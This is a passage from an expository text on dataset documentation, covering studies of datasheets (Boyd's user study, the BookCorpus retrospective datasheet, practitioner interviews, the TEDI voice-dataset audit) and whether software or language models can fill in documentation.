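
The participants worked on their own computers for about 25 minutes, thinking aloud as they planned whether and how to use the data. Boyd recorded their voices and screens. She then interviewed them, starting with neutral questions about their plans and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues. The table shows when each person first mentioned an ethical issue.

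| First mention | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| During the task, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Boyd concludes that engineers with datasheets noticed ethical issues more often and earlier, meaning during the task instead of in the interview. She did not compare how many minutes engineers took to notice issues, because some remarks were too ambiguous to tell when someone had noticed something.

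The gap between 64% and 33% comes from small groups. If datasheets made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 22% of the time. Boyd points out that some participants without a datasheet may have noticed an issue during the task but thought it irrelevant, since all of them could name one by the end of the interview. Participants may have learned from the datasheet mainly that ethics was part of the job, and less about the photographs, but that would still be useful at work.

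The recordings are more convincing than the counts. Ten of the 11 people with a datasheet read at least part of it, and the one who didn't was the only one who never mentioned an issue. Four people mentioned their first issue while reading it. Two had reached the answer about consent, and the other two thought of bias as they read where the photographs came from and how the makers had selected them. This fits the idea behind data statements that plain facts about a dataset can raise ethical questions. Another participant dismissed much of the datasheet as irrelevant, but became uncomfortable on reading that nobody had analyzed how the data might affect the people in it.

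One participant without a datasheet mentioned a well-known project on bias in facial recognition before opening the photographs. After looking at them, the participant judged them "almost uniformly distributed", although about nine in ten appeared to show white people. Someone can be alert to bias and still misjudge a sample by eye, so a written description of its composition helps.

Boyd compared how often the two groups raised ethical issues, not how often they found duplicates, wrong labels or shortcuts. The imbalance was also large and visible, and she had pointed to it in the datasheet. A real datasheet may not mention the fault that matters. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests that followed George Floyd's killing, when many people were thinking about bias in policing.

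The task ended with a plan, so the study can't show whether noticing a problem leads people to fix it. Some participants wanted the faces to match the stores' customers, others wanted equal numbers from each group, and one wanted them to match the population of criminals. Two considered darkening the photographs of light-skinned people, though one of them decided it was probably a bad idea. All four participants who considered replacing the dataset had a datasheet.

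### Writing the missing datasheet for BookCorpus

BookCorpus is a collection of free, self-published books from the ebook website Smashwords. Developers have used it to train more than 30 language models, including Google's BERT and early versions of OpenAI's GPT. Its makers had published little about it beyond six summary statistics and a short description. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, wrote a datasheet for it years later, working through all of Gebru and colleagues' questions and adding some of their own. These are some of the results:

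| Subject of the question | What the files contained |
|---|---|
| Number of records | 7,185 different books, although the makers had reported 11,038 |
| Missing information | 98 empty files, and 655 files shorter than the stated minimum of 20,000 words |
| Errors, noise and redundancy | Many copyright notices, including 788 copies of one telling readers who had not bought the book to do so |
| Identifiable people | Authors' personal email addresses |
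| Genres (an added question) | 26.1% romance, compared with 16.0% of all books listed on Smashwords in 2021 |

The duplicates were easy to find once somebody looked. Bandy and Vincent matched the files by name and then compared the texts line by line with a standard program. They found that 2,930 books appeared more than once, and six of them appeared five times. Some books were in several genre folders. Yet the figure of 11,038 books had gone uncorrected for more than five years while developers trained one model after another on the data.

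The finding about romance is less certain. It compares a collection from about 2014 with the website's catalog in 2021, and readers' and authors' tastes may have changed in between. The percentages for BookCorpus also count duplicates, so a genre whose books were often filed twice would look more common than it was.

It is hard to say how much the datasheet contributed to these discoveries. Its question about the number of records could not expose the duplicates by itself, because the makers had already published the wrong number of books. Outsiders found the error by checking that number against the files. If the makers had filled in a datasheet from memory, they might well have written 11,038 again. Nobody gave a second pair of researchers the same files without the questions, so we can't tell what a careful inspection alone would have found.

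The questions probably widened the search. Someone looking for duplicates has no reason to ask whether an author can withdraw a book. Bandy and Vincent had to answer that question, and they found that at least 406 books still in BookCorpus had been free when its makers collected them, but their authors had since started charging for them.

Other discoveries have depended on the same kind of checking. For example, Dodge and colleagues used it to learn what C4's word list removed, and Xin more recently used it to find the undocumented pattern in GooseReason-0.7M's code questions.

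### When the makers fill in the form

A dataset's makers know more about it than outsiders do, but they may put less effort into describing it. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) gave 14 practitioners at a large technology company the full list of 51 datasheet questions to answer about a dataset each had recently worked with, and interviewed them before and afterward.

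Only one of the 11 completed datasheets the researchers analyzed had consistently detailed answers. Many of the others had single words or short phrases where the question called for a description. When people did not know an answer, they often left it blank or wrote that they were unsure. Only one participant asked a colleague for help, and that was to confirm an answer.

Participants gave particularly poor answers to the questions most closely related to possible harm. Five people said there were no tasks their dataset should not be used for. Others mentioned only restrictions from policies or regulations. One objected to a question about effects on future uses, saying nobody can predict the future. Participants mostly wanted to know whether they were allowed to use a dataset and gave less thought to whether using it was a good idea.

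People who worked with another team's data often did not know how that team had collected it. They accepted this and trusted the other team to have followed the right process, even when the documentation form was full of blanks. This is the opposite of treating a dataset as suspect until tested.

These results may make datasheets look worse than they are. Heger and colleagues stress that they used the questions only to start a discussion, not to evaluate datasheets. They gave participants the whole list at once, long after most of the decisions about the data, whereas Gebru and colleagues want teams to begin before collecting data and to adapt the questions. Ten of the 14 participants chose a dataset that grows continuously, which datasheets were not designed for. One of them wondered how to state the collection period when collection had begun with the company's founding.

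Still, the reasons people gave for their short answers would apply to a better form too. They saw documentation as time taken from work that their employer valued more. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork", one said. The participant with the detailed datasheet spent five to six hours on the exercise, but only one or two of those on the answers and the rest on recording where the team already kept the information.

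Participants did see benefits. Some said the questions made them think, and several wanted to record what colleagues knew before those colleagues left. One team had started recording where its data came from after finding that it couldn't use an otherwise very useful dataset without that information.

Even a good document helps only if people read it. One participant complained that colleagues glance at the team's wiki page and then set up a meeting to ask questions. Boyd's participants were more diligent, but they had 25 minutes set aside for the task and no colleague who knew the data.

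### What published documents leave out

The documentation for published datasets also has gaps. In *TEDI*, Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) examined the documentation of 114 datasets that include human voices, such as speech recordings and videos of people talking. Consent and privacy matter a great deal for these datasets because a voice can identify a person and reveal something about their health.

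TEDI is a list of 143 indicators, each phrased as a question about a dataset's documentation. One is whether the documentation mentions that the people recorded gave consent. The answers are "not applicable", "no", "yes", and "yes with evidence or justification". A team could earn the last answer for voluntary consent by including the message it sent to participants.

Hutiri and colleagues scored each dataset on broad categories rather than on all 143 indicators, and gave a category a "yes" if the documents satisfied any one of its indicators. The consent category has nine indicators, so a dataset could pass by satisfying just one. Because this rule was generous, the low scores are stronger evidence of poor documentation. Of the ethical categories, only ownership, licensing and attribution got a "yes" for more than half the datasets, and naming a license was enough to pass. Documentation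 for datasets scraped from the web or derived from other datasets conspicuously lacked information on privacy and consent.

By contrast, the vast majority of documents covered how well the data worked for its intended task, usually because the makers needed those results for their own paper. Documents were more likely to address ethical questions when people had recorded or supplied the data for the purpose, perhaps because the makers had dealt with those people directly. Most of the datasets with more than 1,000 hours of recordings were scraped, so the datasets with the most people's voices tended to have the least thorough documentation.

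A "yes" in TEDI means only that the documents contain a statement, which may be false. A "no" is also ambiguous, because a team may have obtained consent without mentioning it. Someone who treats data as suspect would still count the omission against the dataset, since a user has no other basis for assuming consent.

Good documentation is scarce even though many templates for it exist. In *From Reflection to Repair*, Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 publications, found in searches up to early 2025, that proposed 51 documentation tools. Thirty-one of the tools appeared between 2022 and 2024. The review also cites work by Bhardwaj and colleagues on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. The most popular datasets generally had a completed description, but the vast majority of datasets on the site did not.

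Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues suggest several reasons why teams don't take up these tools. The tools' designers disagree about what documentation is for. Some want makers to reflect on their choices, some want users to be able to inspect a dataset quickly, and others want to tidy up badly recorded data after the fact. Many tools also add to an individual's work without any support from the organization, and their designers put off connecting them to the software teams already use. Heger and colleagues' participants had asked for that connection.

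The designers rarely consulted the people who would fill in the forms or rely on them. For 30 of the 51 tools, the publications did not mention involving stakeholders in the design. For 10, the designers did involve stakeholders, but they incorporated what the stakeholders said in only two.

These explanations are plausible, but the review based them on researchers' descriptions of their tools, not on following teams that tried a tool and gave up. The review also found that designers seldom tested whether their tools worked as intended. For example, the original proposals for reflective questions included no evidence that makers who answered the questions produced better datasets.

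### Claims that others can check

A skeptic could fairly object that documents record only what their authors already know. If nobody at the company has compared hospitals A and B, nobody will write the comparison down. The blank answers in Heger and colleagues' study support this objection.

The best defense of documentation is that a written claim gives other people something to check. For example, BookCorpus's makers had published the number of books and the minimum length, and Bandy and Vincent found the duplicates and the short files by comparing the data with those claims. Without the stated minimum of 20,000 words, a 9,000-word file might have passed for a complete short story.

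This works only if the claim is precise. Asked about labels, one of Heger and colleagues' participants wrote that the comments were labeled, which gives a reader almost nothing to check. For the X-rays, "images from two hospitals" is true but not very helpful. "4,000 of 5,000 images from hospital A show pneumonia, and 1,000 of 5,000 from hospital B" is still short, anyone with the files can confirm it, and many readers would see the problem at once.

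Checking also requires access to the data. The makers of BookCorpus had stopped distributing it, and Bandy and Vincent could download the original files only because of a security flaw in the makers' website, which the two researchers reported. An outsider can't count on getting a hospital's private records that way. Some claims can't be checked even with the data. An X-ray looks the same whether or not the patient agreed to its use, so a claim about consent needs separate evidence, such as the signed forms.

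International standards specify how to test electronic components, and a component's datasheet includes test results. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet for a dataset is not meant to prove what the dataset contains, so the comparison with electronics is misleading on this point. A team that treats its training data as suspect therefore can't accept a completed datasheet in place of a testing report, but it can test the claims the datasheet makes.

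### Which answers software can supply

Many of Heger and colleagues' participants wanted software to fill in as much of the documentation as possible, partly to keep it up to date. Of the 51 tools in the 2026 review, 25 relied on people to write the answers, 17 combined human and automated input, and nine were almost fully automated. Partly and almost fully automated tools have become more common in recent years, as language models have improved. Hutiri and colleagues phrased their indicators so that software might later extract the answers from existing documents, but they did this work by hand.

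Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because the makers are supposed to reflect while they write, which they have less occasion to do if a program writes the answers. This argument is weaker for questions about file counts, since few people gain insight by counting files. A script could have reported the duplicates and empty files in BookCorpus on the day of its release, and more reliably than its makers could from memory. But no script can work out from the files why a team collected the data or which uses it wanted to rule out.

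A language model could also draft answers to those questions, but they would depend on the material it was given. Given only the paper that introduced BookCorpus, it would probably repeat that there were 11,038 books. It might also fill a gap with something plausible, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did when it added familiar stereotypes that survey respondents had not mentioned. A fluent guess can hide the fact that nobody knows the answer, which a blank would show. It is safer to have software calculate whatever it can from the files and have the makers write the rest, leaving a blank where they don't know.
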